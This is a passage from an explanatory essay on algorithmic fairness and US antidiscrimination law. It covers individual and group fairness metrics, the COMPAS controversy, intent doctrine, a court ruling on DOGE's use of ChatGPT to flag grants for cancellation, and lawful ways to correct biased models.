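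The EEOC also planned to rescind the interpretive part of its Uniform Guidelines, which contains the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Rescission would not end disparate-impact liability, because Congress put both the plaintiff's claim and the employer's defense in the statute. Employers would lose an official method of proving that defense, although courts might still find the Guidelines' reasoning persuasive. The EEOC (2026) says that it can make binding Title VII rules only about procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

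The effect on private claims differs from statute to statute:

| Law | What a private plaintiff can do now |
|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | Sue a government, but only with proof of discriminatory purpose |
| Title VII | Sue an employer for disparate impact, using the three steps from 1991 |
| Fair Housing Act | Sue for disparate impact, subject to the safeguards in *Inclusive Communities* |
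| Title VI | Sue for intentional discrimination only |
| Voting Rights Act, Section 2 | Challenge a district map on evidence that supports a strong inference of intentional discrimination |
| State and local laws | Depends on the law; some have their own disparate-impact standards |

The December 2025 rule has more effect under Title VI than the June opinion has under Title VII. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations. Only federal agencies could enforce them, so when the Justice Department repealed its own regulations, nobody could enforce them in the programs it funds.

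A rejected job applicant can still sue under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC, but may have to pay for the statistics and expert witnesses that the agency might once have provided. Employers also can't safely rely on the opinion to stop validating their tests, because a judge may reject the Office's reading, and the employer would then have to prove business necessity under the statute. State agencies can bring cases as well, and the National Law Review notes that a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

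## Defining similarity in individual fairness metrics

Auditing a hiring tool for bias requires a measurable definition of fairness. Computer scientists have proposed many, and one, called individual fairness, closely resembles the legal rule that similarly situated people should be treated alike. Under this definition, which *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed, the more alike two people are for the task at hand, the more alike a model should treat them.

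Dwork and colleagues were dissatisfied with definitions of fairness that only compare groups. An employer could interview equal proportions of minority and other applicants but deliberately choose the weakest minority applicants, to build a case for not hiring from that group later. The employer would satisfy a definition based on group interview rates, even though strong minority applicants were denied interviews.

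### The formula and an example

A model satisfies the definition if, for every pair of people x and y:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

M is the model, and Mx is the set of chances it gives person x, such as a 90 percent chance of admission and a 10 percent chance of rejection. D measures how far apart two people's chances are. With only two possible outcomes, the simplest D is the difference between their chances of the good one. d measures how different the two people are for the task, typically from 0 (alike in every relevant way) to 1. D may not exceed d, so the model may not treat two people more differently than they differ for the task.

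In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) gives the example of two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a wealthier family, but the similarity measure ignores wealth, so the distance between the applicants (d) is only 0.01. The model scores the wealthier applicant 0.9 and the other 0.7, so the distance between their scores (D) is 0.2. The model fails the fairness test because D is greater than d.

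Now suppose the college wants students who can pay full tuition, so it counts wealth as a relevant difference and sets d at 0.3. The model then passes with the same scores. Similarly, in *Royster Guano*, Pitney considered two companies alike and Brandeis considered them different because the justices attributed different purposes to the tax exemption.

Whoever defines the similarity metric d must first settle on a purpose, as a judge must, but the purpose doesn't appear in the formula, so this decision is easy to overlook. In one respect the scheme is stricter than rational-basis review. Dwork and colleagues did not trust the company using the model to choose the metric. They expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organization would propose it, and they wanted it to be public. By contrast, a government defending a law under rational-basis review can rely on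 a purpose its lawyers first thought of in court.

### Where the measure comes from

Experts or a public authority could define the similarity measure. Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying the measure was among the hardest parts of their scheme, and that in practice the measure would probably be society's "current best approximation to the truth". They mentioned medical software that finds heart patients with similar test results as a possible starting point. Fleisher doubts that such software would help, because a measure built for diagnosis is unlikely to include the necessary judgments about fairness.

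*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) objects that agreeing on a measure of similarity would itself seem to require solving a problem of fairness. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), people can understand similarity in several competing ways, and even those who agree on one will struggle to measure it because it involves subjective and personal parts of people's lives.

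Fleisher also argues that experts sometimes cannot produce a number. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Their grades and SAT scores are the same. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't choose. If this means that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, their distances must be equal both before and after the retake. No set of numbers can satisfy this, because the retake brought Claire closer to the ideal and left Bridget's distance unchanged.

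A regulator could still impose a rough number, as legislators do when they set a driving age, but would have to defend it as a policy choice.

Another option is to show many people pairs of applicants and ask how similar each pair is. People may recognize similarity even if they can't define it, and averaging their answers cancels out random mistakes, though not a bias that most of them share. Suppose two applicants really differ by 0.1, but judges tend to rate the difference at 0.3 because one applicant has a foreign accent. A thousand ratings will still average about 0.3, and the model may then treat the two applicants three times as differently as it should. Fleisher recommends also checking such models with group statistics, which can reveal a bias that everyone missed.

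Researchers have also tried to learn the measure from data, for example by sorting people into clusters and treating members of the same cluster as similar. But the data may reflect past discrimination. In another of Fleisher's examples, a college's past admissions committees preferred white applicants, and white students did better afterwards because the college and employers treated black students worse. Race therefore predicts success in that data, so a measure based on predicted success could count race as a relevant difference, and a discriminatory model would pass as fair. Leaving race out of the data is not enough, because other features can stand in for it.

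### Bad models that pass and ordinary rules that fail

Westen's objection that equality is an empty idea applies directly to this definition. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the principle of consistency empty because it needs a separate notion of fairness to determine which cases are similar. Fleisher agrees that individual fairness cannot define fairness, but considers the reply that the similarity measure records people's judgments about what matters in one place, so that anyone can check a model against them. This is useful, though much more modest than defining fairness.

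The definition also permits treatment that is equally bad for everyone. A model that rejects every college applicant passes, because D is always 0. A crime prediction model still passes if someone arbitrarily raises every person's risk score by the same amount. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) explores other ways to satisfy the condition without being fair.

Dwork and colleagues knew that a model treating everyone identically always satisfies individual fairness. They relied on the company's interest in useful predictions to rule out such models, but a company's interests may not match those of the people it judges. A similar problem arises in *Palmer v. Thompson*, in which Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to everybody. The closure would satisfy individual fairness, which cannot take account of the council's reasons.

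On the other hand, the definition forbids many ordinary rules, such as the pass mark of 40 on Test 21. If d is the difference in scores divided by the maximum of 80, applicants who scored 39 and 40 differ by only 0.0125, but one has failed and the other has passed, so D is 1. To satisfy the condition, the police department would have to use a lottery in which applicants' chances rose gradually with their scores. If someone with a score of 0 had no chance, someone with 40 could have at most a 50 percent chance. A minimum driving age has the same problem, as Johnson and Jordan pointed out in earlier work that Fleisher cites. Courts routinely uphold such cutoffs, so here individual fairness demands far more than the Constitution does.

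### Binns on individual and group fairness

Group fairness requires some statistic, such as the acceptance rate, to be equal across groups. Researchers often describe it as competing with individual fairness. Pessach and Shmueli (2020) observe in a survey of the field that equalizing acceptance rates may mean treating two similar people differently because they belong to different groups. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes an employer who adjusts a model so that it stops favoring men for interviews. A rejected man then points to women with very similar qualifications who were invited.

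Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. The man's complaint holds only if the same qualifications mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose a college concludes that students in Group A score 100 points lower on the SAT because they face obstacles that students in Group B do not. It can then treat a Group A applicant who scored 1500 as similar to a Group B applicant who scored 1600, and individual fairness will require that they have similar chances of admission. The same belief could justify equal acceptance rates for the two groups. If the college thinks instead that the gap comes from students' free choices, it has little reason to adjust for the gap or equalize acceptance rates.

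A theorem by Dwork and colleagues supports this. With the simplest version of D, the largest gap in acceptance rates that individual fairness allows is the average distance between members of the two groups when they are matched as closely as possible. Suppose everyone in Group A scores 1500, everyone in Group B scores 1600, and 100 points count as a distance of 0.1. The acceptance rates may then differ by up to 10 percentage points. After the adjustment, the distance is 0, so the rates must be equal.

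Binns is right that the metrics need not conflict once someone has decided why the groups' scores differ. But people usually disagree about the reason, and an institution may have little evidence either way. A state college that adjusts scores by race also faces strict scrutiny, because it classifies students by race. Some adjustments avoid this problem. Binns mentions an applicant who took an exam in a second language and may therefore be more able than another with the same score. Montgomery County's local norming adjusts scores by school.

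Binns also argues that even individual fairness relies on generalizing about a person from others like them, because the model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. A person with unusual circumstances may need a human to consider what the data leave out.

### Adding effort to the measure

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, tried to include a moral judgment about effort in the similarity measure. Under an ordinary measure, two people with identical résumés count as alike even if one had to work much harder for hers.

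One definition of effort is modeled on Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. Inertia replaces mass and means disadvantages outside a person's control, such as growing up poor. Acceleration is the trend in a relevant feature. For example, an annual income that rises from $60,000 to $90,000 and then to $100,000 counts as positive effort because it is still increasing. People with more inertia get more credit for the same trend.

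To find out whether people care about trends, they ran an online experiment with 149 college graduates living in the United States. Each participant saw graphs of either defendants' yearly arrests or households' yearly incomes over four years. Participants rated how different two defendants or households were in trend, in total and overall. They also assigned scores they considered fair for the risk of committing a violent crime or failing to pay a credit card balance. The table shows how strongly the ratings for trend and total correlated with participants' other judgments.

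| | Overall difference | Difference in risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests: trend | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Arrests: total | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Incomes: trend | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Incomes: total | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The trend mattered more than the total in every comparison, and the differences were statistically significant. But participants may not have been thinking about effort, since a household whose income is rising may also be more likely to pay its bills. One participant said the end of the graph matters because that is when a bank would make its decision. The experiment also did not test inertia, the other half of the formula.

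Inertia causes the most serious problem. The datasets had no information about anyone's childhood, so Nguyen and colleagues used race as a stand-in. They divided each racial group's 2012 child poverty rate by the highest rate, which was 39 percent for black children. This gives black people an inertia of 1 and white people, whose rate was 13 percent, an inertia of 0.33. For the income data, effort is inertia multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the income trend and equals 0.5 when income is flat.

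A black person with a flat income therefore gets an effort score of 0.5, while a white person cannot score above 0.33, however fast his income grows. A white person who grew up poor gets no credit for that disadvantage, while a black person who grew up rich gets full credit. The income trend is also crude, because with four years of data it depends only on the second and fourth years. As calculated, the score measures race at least as much as effort, and a public agency that used it would be classifying people by race.

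Nguyen and colleagues also compared three common types of model that predicted missed credit card payments for 704 households. A model scored 1 for each pair of households that satisfied Dwork's condition and less for each pair that did not. With effort and total income weighted equally, the average score was 0.91 for a random forest, 0.88 for logistic regression and 0.80 for XGBoost. Using weights taken from the experiment lowered each average by 0.01. But a model that made the same prediction for every household would score 1, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each model's predictions vary.

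### Misquoted cases

Nguyen and colleagues argue in an appendix that, under case law, both individual and group fairness are relevant to equal protection. They quote three Supreme Court decisions but misattribute two of the quotations.

Justice White wrote that "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike" in his majority opinion in *Cleburne*, 65 years after *Royster Guano*, the case to which the words have been credited. The quotation omits Justice Pitney's requirement in *Royster Guano* of a "fair and substantial relation" to the law's object. Someone designing a similarity measure needs that requirement most, because it explains which differences count.

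They also credit the U.S. Supreme Court in *Cleburne* with a sentence about a judgment that "two individuals or groups are entitled to be treated equally". They call this a synergy of group and individual fairness. The official report of the decision shows that the sentence is from Justice Marshall's separate opinion, which only two other justices joined, so it does not state the Court's view.

In that sentence, Marshall was explaining why courts review some classifications more closely than others. He was not discussing group statistics either. He thought judges had no constitutional basis for presuming equal treatment in economic regulation, where no norm of equality requires as many opticians as optometrists. Just before that sentence, he wrote that the need for closer review depends on "constitutional principle, not mathematics". His sentence fits Fleisher's criticism better, because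 it makes discrimination depend on a prior judgment about who is entitled to equal treatment.

The third quotation, the remark in *Davis* that impact is "not irrelevant", is accurate. Once the other two are corrected, the appendix supports the narrower claim that the Court has endorsed similar treatment as a principle and accepts group outcomes as evidence of purpose, but has not combined the two into a single standard of fairness in these cases.

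Other machine-learning papers use legal terms carelessly. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (Mougan and Brand, 2023) links disparate treatment to a model's predictions and disparate impact to its errors. But courts usually measure disparate impact by selection rates, which come from the model's predictions, not its errors.

### Similarity without a test of reasons

Individual fairness, like the legal principle, judges how a person was treated by comparison with how others were treated. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, point out that two people are enough to prove a violation. Grace Olech's claim against Willowbrook similarly compared the village's demand on her with its demands on other owners. But the formula does not identify which of the two people was mistreated, which a plaintiff must do. Ben-David and colleagues suggest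 specifying which outcomes are better to solve this.

More importantly, individual fairness does not test the reasons for treating people differently. An analyst could imitate White's method in *Cleburne* by writing a separate similarity measure for each of the city's reasons. Under a measure based on flood risk, the group home and a nursing home are close together, so the city fails the test by treating them differently. But under a measure based on how much the neighbors fear the residents, the two homes are far apart, and the city passes. White refused to count that fear as a reason, but the formula provides no basis for excluding it.

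The formula also has no equivalent of the levels of review that courts use. Suppose a model gives two equally qualified applicants chances of 0.9 and 0.7. Under individual fairness, the violation is the same whether the model relied on their race or on the order in which they applied, although a court would treat the use of race far more seriously.

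## Reading group fairness metrics as legal evidence

Group fairness metrics compare whole groups, whereas individual fairness compares people two at a time. A group metric might compare how often a model rejects members of each group, or how often it is wrong about them. A lawyer may want to use these rates as evidence because they resemble the failure rates in *Davis*. But the same decisions can satisfy one group metric and violate another, and no group metric covers every question a court asks.

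### Five metrics from one table

Suppose a county tests a model that predicts which defendants will commit another crime. It runs the model on 2,000 defendants whom judges have already released and checks two years later who reoffended.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label, reoffended | 400 | 160 |
| High-risk label, did not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Low-risk label, reoffended | 100 | 40 |
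| Low-risk label, did not reoffend | 400 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the formulas below, Y is 1 for a defendant who reoffended and 0 for one who did not. Ŷ is the model's prediction, 1 for high risk and 0 for low risk, and S is the defendant's group. P means the share of people, and the vertical bar means "among", so P(Ŷ=1 | S=A) is the share of Group A that the model labeled high risk. Pessach and Shmueli explain that in practice analysts usually allow a small gap instead of requiring exact equality.

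- Demographic parity requires the model to label the same share of each group high risk: P(Ŷ=1 | S=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=B). The shares are 50 and 20 percent, so the model fails by 30 percentage points.
- The disparate impact ratio divides one group's rate of good outcomes by the other's. A low-risk label is the good outcome here, so the ratio is P(Ŷ=0 | S=A) ÷ P(Ŷ=0 | S=B) = 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625. The usual threshold is 0.8, taken from the four-fifths rule.
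- Equal opportunity looks only at people who reoffended: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=B). The model labeled 400 of 500 such people in Group A high risk and 160 of 200 in Group B. Both shares are 80 percent, so it passes.
- Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who did not reoffend: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, S=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, S=B). The model wrongly labeled 100 of 500 in Group A high risk, or 20 percent, but only 40 of 800 in Group B, or 5 percent. It fails.
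- Calibration requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate. If R is the score, P(Y=1 | R=r, S=A) = P(Y=1 | R=r, S=B) for every value r. This model has only two scores. Among people with a high-risk label, 80 percent of each group reoffended. Among people with a low-risk label, 20 percent of Group A did but only 5 percent of Group B, so the model is calibrated for one label and not the other.

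Researchers call equality at the high-risk label alone "predictive parity," and people often mean this when they call a yes-or-no tool "calibrated."

Whether the model satisfies equal opportunity depends on which outcome counts as positive. The metric suits decisions such as hiring, where a positive prediction gives a qualified person something she wants. A defendant wants the low-risk label. If the county treats that label as positive, equal opportunity compares how often people in each group who did not reoffend received it. The model then fails, because it gave the label to 80 percent of those people in Group A and 95 percent in Group B.

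Demographic parity has a different weakness. Pessach and Shmueli also point out that a perfectly accurate model can fail it. In the county's data, 500 members of Group A and 200 members of Group B reoffended. A model that made no mistakes would label exactly those people high risk, and the gap would still be 30 points.

### Why the metrics conflict

A high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, yet members of Group A who stay out of trouble are four times as likely to receive one. The cause is the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffended. An identity connects the quantities:

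FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model labeled high risk. The base rate (p) is the share of all people who reoffended. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffended. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the model labeled low risk.

The identity only restates the counts in the table. In a group of N members, N × p reoffend, and the model correctly labels N × p × (1−FNR) of those high risk. For each correct high-risk label, there are on average (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.8 means one wrong label for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct high-risk labels by this ratio gives the number of wrong ones. Dividing that by N × (1−p), the number of people who did not reoffend, gives the FPR.

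In the example, both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2:

- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20
- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

The county could make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up something else. It could raise Group B's rate to 20 percent by wrongly labeling another 120 of its members high risk, but then only half of the group's high-risk labels would be correct. Or it could lower Group A's rate to 5 percent and keep the label equally reliable for both groups, but the model would then correctly flag only 100 of the 500 people in Group A who reoffended.

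A model whose predictions are always right avoids the conflict. Pessach and Shmueli also mention a model that puts everyone in one class, but that model does not avoid it when base rates differ. If the county labels everybody high risk, the label is right for 50 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B.

The conflict became a public controversy in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts in Florida and many other states have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. According to Pessach and Shmueli's summary of the findings, it falsely predicted future crimes by black defendants at twice the rate for white defendants, and it more often underestimated the risk from white defendants. Its overall accuracy was similar for both. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that a given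 score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for either race.

Both sides could be right, because ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates while Northpointe compared something close to PPV. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used the identity to show that an imperfect tool cannot equalize all three measures across groups whose base rates differ. In this data, Black defendants had a higher recorded rate of reoffending.

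The recorded rate came from arrests, though, and arrests depend on the police as well as on the people they arrest. Mayson (2019) distinguishes two possible sources of racial disparity in crime data: unequal law enforcement and unequal rates of committing crimes. Suppose 30 percent of each group uses illegal drugs, but police arrest 50 percent of the users in Group A and 20 percent of those in Group B. The arrest rates are then 15 and 6 percent. A model that predicted drug arrests perfectly would satisfy both equalized odds and calibration, but it would label members of Group A high risk 2.5 times as often even though both groups use drugs at the same rate.

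### What each metric can show a court

| Metric | Legal question it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Does the tool burden one group more? | Whether a relevant difference explains the gap |
| Disparate impact ratio | Is the gap large enough to start a Title VII case? | Whether the employer can justify the tool |
| Equal opportunity | Does the tool treat people with the same later outcome alike? | Whether that outcome makes people similarly situated |
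| Equalized odds | Do wrong predictions of both kinds fall equally on each group? | How many errors of each kind the law tolerates |
| Calibration | Does a score mean the same thing for each group? | Whether a less harmful tool would work as well |

A gap on any of the five may be evidence of a discriminatory purpose, but none of them measures purpose.

Even for impact, an analyst has to choose a benchmark. The county compared Group A's defendants with Group B's, which gave a ratio of 2.5. If the county has 10,000 residents in Group A and 40,000 in Group B, the model labeled 5 percent of Group A's residents high risk and 0.5 percent of Group B's, a ratio of 10. The larger ratio includes the effect of whom the police arrested, so it describes the whole system better but the model less well. The admissions cases involve much the same dispute, over whether to use applicants or school-age children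 as the benchmark.

The metrics also differ in which people they compare. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants who claim that prosecutors singled them out because of race to show that similarly situated people of another race were not prosecuted. Demographic parity compares whole groups, whether or not their members are similarly situated. Equalized odds compares people who are alike in whether they later reoffended, but nobody knows that when a judge decides whether to release them. A court might well prefer to compare defendants with similar charges and criminal records, and the gap between groups could then shrink, grow or disappear.

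Of the group fairness metrics, calibration is the most relevant to whether a government can justify using a score. If a score of 7 means a 60 percent chance of reoffending for one group and 30 percent for another, a county would struggle to explain why it treats people with that score alike. Test 21 may have had the same fault. Under rational-basis review, however, a government might not need calibrated scores.

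Good calibration does not rule out discrimination either. Suppose black and white defendants from the same neighborhood reoffend at the same rate, and an official wants the model to label more black defendants high risk. He could ignore individual records and score all defendants by neighborhood alone. A black defendant with a clean record would then get the same score as a neighbor with ten convictions. The scores would still be calibrated by race, even though the official acted with a discriminatory purpose.

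### A study of recidivism tools

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, who also proposed effort-aware fairness, looked for group fairness metrics in legal sources for *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025). They searched the legal database Westlaw for terms such as "fairness", "Equal Protection" and "AI", and followed citations between cases. They then discarded decisions that later courts had overturned and summarized each remaining source's discussion of fairness or risk assessment. This method can find examples of a legal position, but it does not measure how often courts take it.

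They concluded that the Constitution supports group fairness, individual fairness and what they call procedural fairness, which concerns the inputs a model may use. They found group and procedural fairness in statutes and regulations, but not individual fairness. California, for example, requires information about a pretrial tool's risk levels by race, gender and ZIP code, and about its predictive accuracy by race and gender. An Illinois statute bars the state's tool from discriminating by race, gender, education, socioeconomic status or neighborhood.

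Their constitutional argument has the same limits as their work on effort. It relies largely on the same three quotations, two of which are misattributed.

States disagree about which inputs a risk assessment may use, though nobody seems to defend using race. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), accepted COMPAS's use of gender because it "promotes accuracy", while a New Jersey statute forbids pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender. New York requires officials to consider a sex offender's age at the first offense, and rules in Pennsylvania and California list both age and sex as risk factors.

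These sources do not settle the equal protection question. Loomis argued that using gender violated due process, and he did not bring an equal protection claim. Nguyen and colleagues also treat *Flores v. Stanford* (2021) as an implicit stance against using age. In that case, a federal court in New York let an expert inspect COMPAS data to help plaintiffs test their claim that the tool punished juvenile offenders for their youth, but allowing the inspection did not decide whether the claim was correct.

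Nguyen and colleagues propose replacing the three levels of scrutiny with continuous ranges. They point out that the Supreme Court does not treat all strict-scrutiny traits the same way. A state may require police officers, public school teachers and probation officers to be citizens, though it could never reserve those jobs for one race. On their scale, a trait that calls for enough scrutiny would pass three thresholds, and developers would then have to exclude it from a model's inputs, equalize some statistic across the groups it defines, and ignore it when judging whether two people are similar.

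An earlier experiment by the same group gives this some support. Most participants wanted race, sex and age excluded from a risk tool's inputs. Their judgments of how similar two defendants were suggested that sex and age could count but race should not. Such surveys can help a legislature decide what the public will accept. But the threshold for equal statistics misdescribes constitutional law, because no level of scrutiny requires equal error rates.

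### Whose purpose counts

Only the people who build and use a model, not the model itself, can have a purpose in the sense that *Feeney* requires. The developer chooses the inputs and what the model predicts, such as any new arrest or an arrest for a violent crime. The developer also sets the threshold for a high-risk label, often with the agency. Any of these choices can widen a racial gap. For example, if police make far more drug arrests in black neighborhoods, a model that predicts any arrest will probably produce a larger gap than one that predicts only arrests for violent crimes.

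Under *Feeney*, it matters why someone made the choice. A county that predicts all arrests because it has more data on them, and accepts the larger gap, has acted in spite of the harm. If an email shows that another county chose the same target to detain more black defendants, that county has acted because of the harm. The two counties' models could have identical code and identical scores on all five metrics.

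Pessach and Shmueli write that a model trained without data on protected traits is unlikely to produce disparate treatment. That is reasonable if nobody was trying to discriminate. But a developer can choose ZIP codes in order to discriminate by race, just as Alabama redrew Tuskegee's boundary to exclude Black voters without mentioning race.

The outcome is less clear when the developer and the agency are different. Most states' risk tools come from private companies, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and the Equal Protection Clause does not normally bind those companies. Suppose a vendor included ZIP codes in order to raise black defendants' scores, and a county bought the model without knowing this. A challenger could argue that the county adopted the vendor's choice along with the model. In *Hunter v. Underwood*, the Supreme Court held Alabama to the intent of the people who drafted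 its voting rule in 1901. But those drafters were acting for the state, and the vendor may not have been. The challenger's argument is considerably stronger if the county hired the vendor to design the tool and let it choose the inputs.

An agency's own decision to keep using a model is easier to attribute to the agency. Suppose a county learns from an audit that its model's false positive rates are 20 percent for one group and 5 percent for another, and the county changes nothing. Under *Feeney*, the county's knowledge of the gap is not enough to prove discriminatory purpose.

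Refusing a better model would be stronger evidence. The vendor might offer a free update that is just as accurate and cuts the difference in false positive rates from 15 points to 5, and the county, which has installed every previous update, might reject this one without explanation. This refusal can itself create liability under Title VII, but under the Clause it only supports an inference of discriminatory purpose, as do the departures from normal procedure that Powell listed in *Arlington Heights*. The county could still answer that it distrusted the vendor's tests or had no staff to check them.

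Someone challenging a model has one advantage over Warren McCleskey. His statistics covered hundreds of juries, each responsible only for its own decisions. A model applies one formula to everybody, so an expert can change a single input and see what happens to the score. The expert needs access to the model to do this, and in *Flores* the company that owns COMPAS imposed strict confidentiality limits on the plaintiffs' expert. Rebecca Wexler, whose work Nguyen and colleagues cite, argued in 2018 that courts should not let companies use trade secrets in this way against criminal defendants. Full access would show the expert what the formula does, but the expert might still need emails or minutes to learn why someone chose it.

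### When the government blames the model

A government agency that used a chatbot to select grants for cancellation has already tried to deny responsibility for the chatbot's answers. In April 2025, the federal government canceled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million, that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had picked. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ruled that the cancellations violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment, as well as the First Amendment and limits on DOGE's authority.

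Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, entered each grant's description into ChatGPT and asked whether it related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), requesting a yes or no and a brief explanation. The government canceled 1,057 grants that this review had connected with DEI. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrant" and "Gay".

ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because it would recognize their contributions. It answered no for a program that brought veterans in West Texas together to discuss war literature, because the program "focuses on veterans." McMahon used this comparison much as White had used the nursing home in *Cleburne*. The government said it wanted to reward merit and reduce waste, but those reasons applied equally to both projects, and the difference she saw was race. She held that strict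 scrutiny applied to the racial classifications and that the cancellations would fail even rational-basis review.

The government argued that any discriminatory classification came from ChatGPT. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool and written the question, and Fox had copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to choose grants. The government could not name one case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and kept the grant. Fox also testified that he had done nothing to make sure that ChatGPT would not discriminate by race in what it labelled DEI. When shown ChatGPT's answer about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on black people during Reconstruction, he agreed with it because the film focused on "a singular race".

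Under McMahon's reasoning, an agency that adopts an AI system's classifications is responsible for them. That seems right, and it should also apply to a risk score that a county buys. But a county can be responsible for a decision without having a discriminatory purpose. McMahon treated the case as one of explicit classification, so the plaintiffs did not need to prove a disparate impact or a hidden motive, and the ruling did not rely on any of the five metrics. ChatGPT's explanations explicitly mentioned race, but a county's risk model might produce only a number. A challenger would then have to prove discriminatory purpose under *Davis* and *Feeney*.

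The equal protection ruling also has a weak point, because the spreadsheets sorted projects by subject, not scholars by race. A white historian could lose a grant for writing about black history. McMahon treated sorting by subject as sorting by race without much explanation, and an appeals court may want more. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, 2026, according to *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the companion case.

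### Does a test of intent suit algorithms?

Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, argued that constitutional doctrine is poorly suited to evaluating the racial effects of tools that predict crime. The law review essay *Beyond More Accurate Algorithms* describes him as objecting to the concept of intent itself, conscious or not, because it does not capture how algorithms interact with existing inequality. A model trained on arrest records can reproduce a pattern of unequal policing even if its developer, the county and every judge who sees its scores do not want it to.

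The essay nevertheless applies the law professor Mario Barnes's modified version of an intent test to racially biased risk tools. There is a good practical case for keeping some kind of intent test. Developers have to specify a target and a list of inputs, and they often write down their reasons, whereas human decision-makers are seldom so explicit. Fox's question to ChatGPT, his search terms and the spreadsheet of explanations gave McMahon better evidence than the plaintiffs had in *Arlington Heights*.

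Huq has the stronger argument about models that learn a harmful pattern nobody chose. More thorough records will not help a challenger in these cases, because they will show that officials wanted accurate predictions and accepted the gap between groups. The intent test works better when someone chose a target, an input or a question because of race. The test also gives officials little reason to look for a gap, since an audit creates evidence that a challenger might use and being unaware of a gap does not violate the Clause.

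Legislatures can require the audit anyway, as California does, or impose liability for an unjustified gap. But *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026) describes the Supreme Court's current interpretation of the Equal Protection Clause as a longer-term threat to antidiscrimination law than the Trump administration's retreat from disparate-impact liability. A later president can reverse an executive order but cannot overturn the Court's interpretation of the Constitution.

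## Correcting an algorithm without unlawful use of race

An audit may show that a city's model approves far fewer black applicants than white ones. The city can correct the model in several ways. These differ mainly in whether an applicant's own race can change the result, and therefore in how likely they are to trigger strict scrutiny. The table lists them roughly from most to least legal risk.

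| Correction | Where race enters | Could changing only an applicant's recorded race change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | The pass mark | Yes |
| Race as an input | The score | Yes |
| Race in training only | The process that shapes the model | No, but the model may infer race from other data |
| Race in auditing only | A report on the results | No |
| Search among race-blind models | The choice of model | No |
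| Changed prediction target | At most, the reason for the change | No |

Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argued that courts would probably treat many standard fairness methods as a form of affirmative action. They meant mainly the methods in the first three rows.

### Separate thresholds

Suppose a city lends money to small businesses and gives each applicant a credit score. A score means the same thing for both groups, but the groups' scores differ:

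| Score | Would repay | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 400 | 100 |
| 70 | 80% | 300 | 150 |
| 60 | 60% | 150 | 450 |
| 50 | 40% | 150 | 300 |

The city lends to anyone who scores 70 or higher. Among applicants who would repay, 600 of 750 white applicants get a loan (80 percent), compared with 210 of 600 black applicants (35 percent). The model therefore fails equal opportunity, the metric that compares these two rates. If the city lowers the cutoff to 60 for black applicants only, 480 of the 600 who would repay get a loan, and both rates are 80 percent.

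But the city now refuses a white applicant who scored 60 and lends to a black applicant with the same score and the same chance of repaying. They are alike in what matters to a lender, and only their race explains the difference. Lowering one group's cutoff by 10 points has the same effect as adding 10 points to its scores. Ho and Xiang compared this method with the University of Michigan's old admissions system, which gave underrepresented minorities 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. The Supreme Court struck that system down in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Private companies can't freely use the method either, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoffs by race on employment tests and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids race-based lending decisions.

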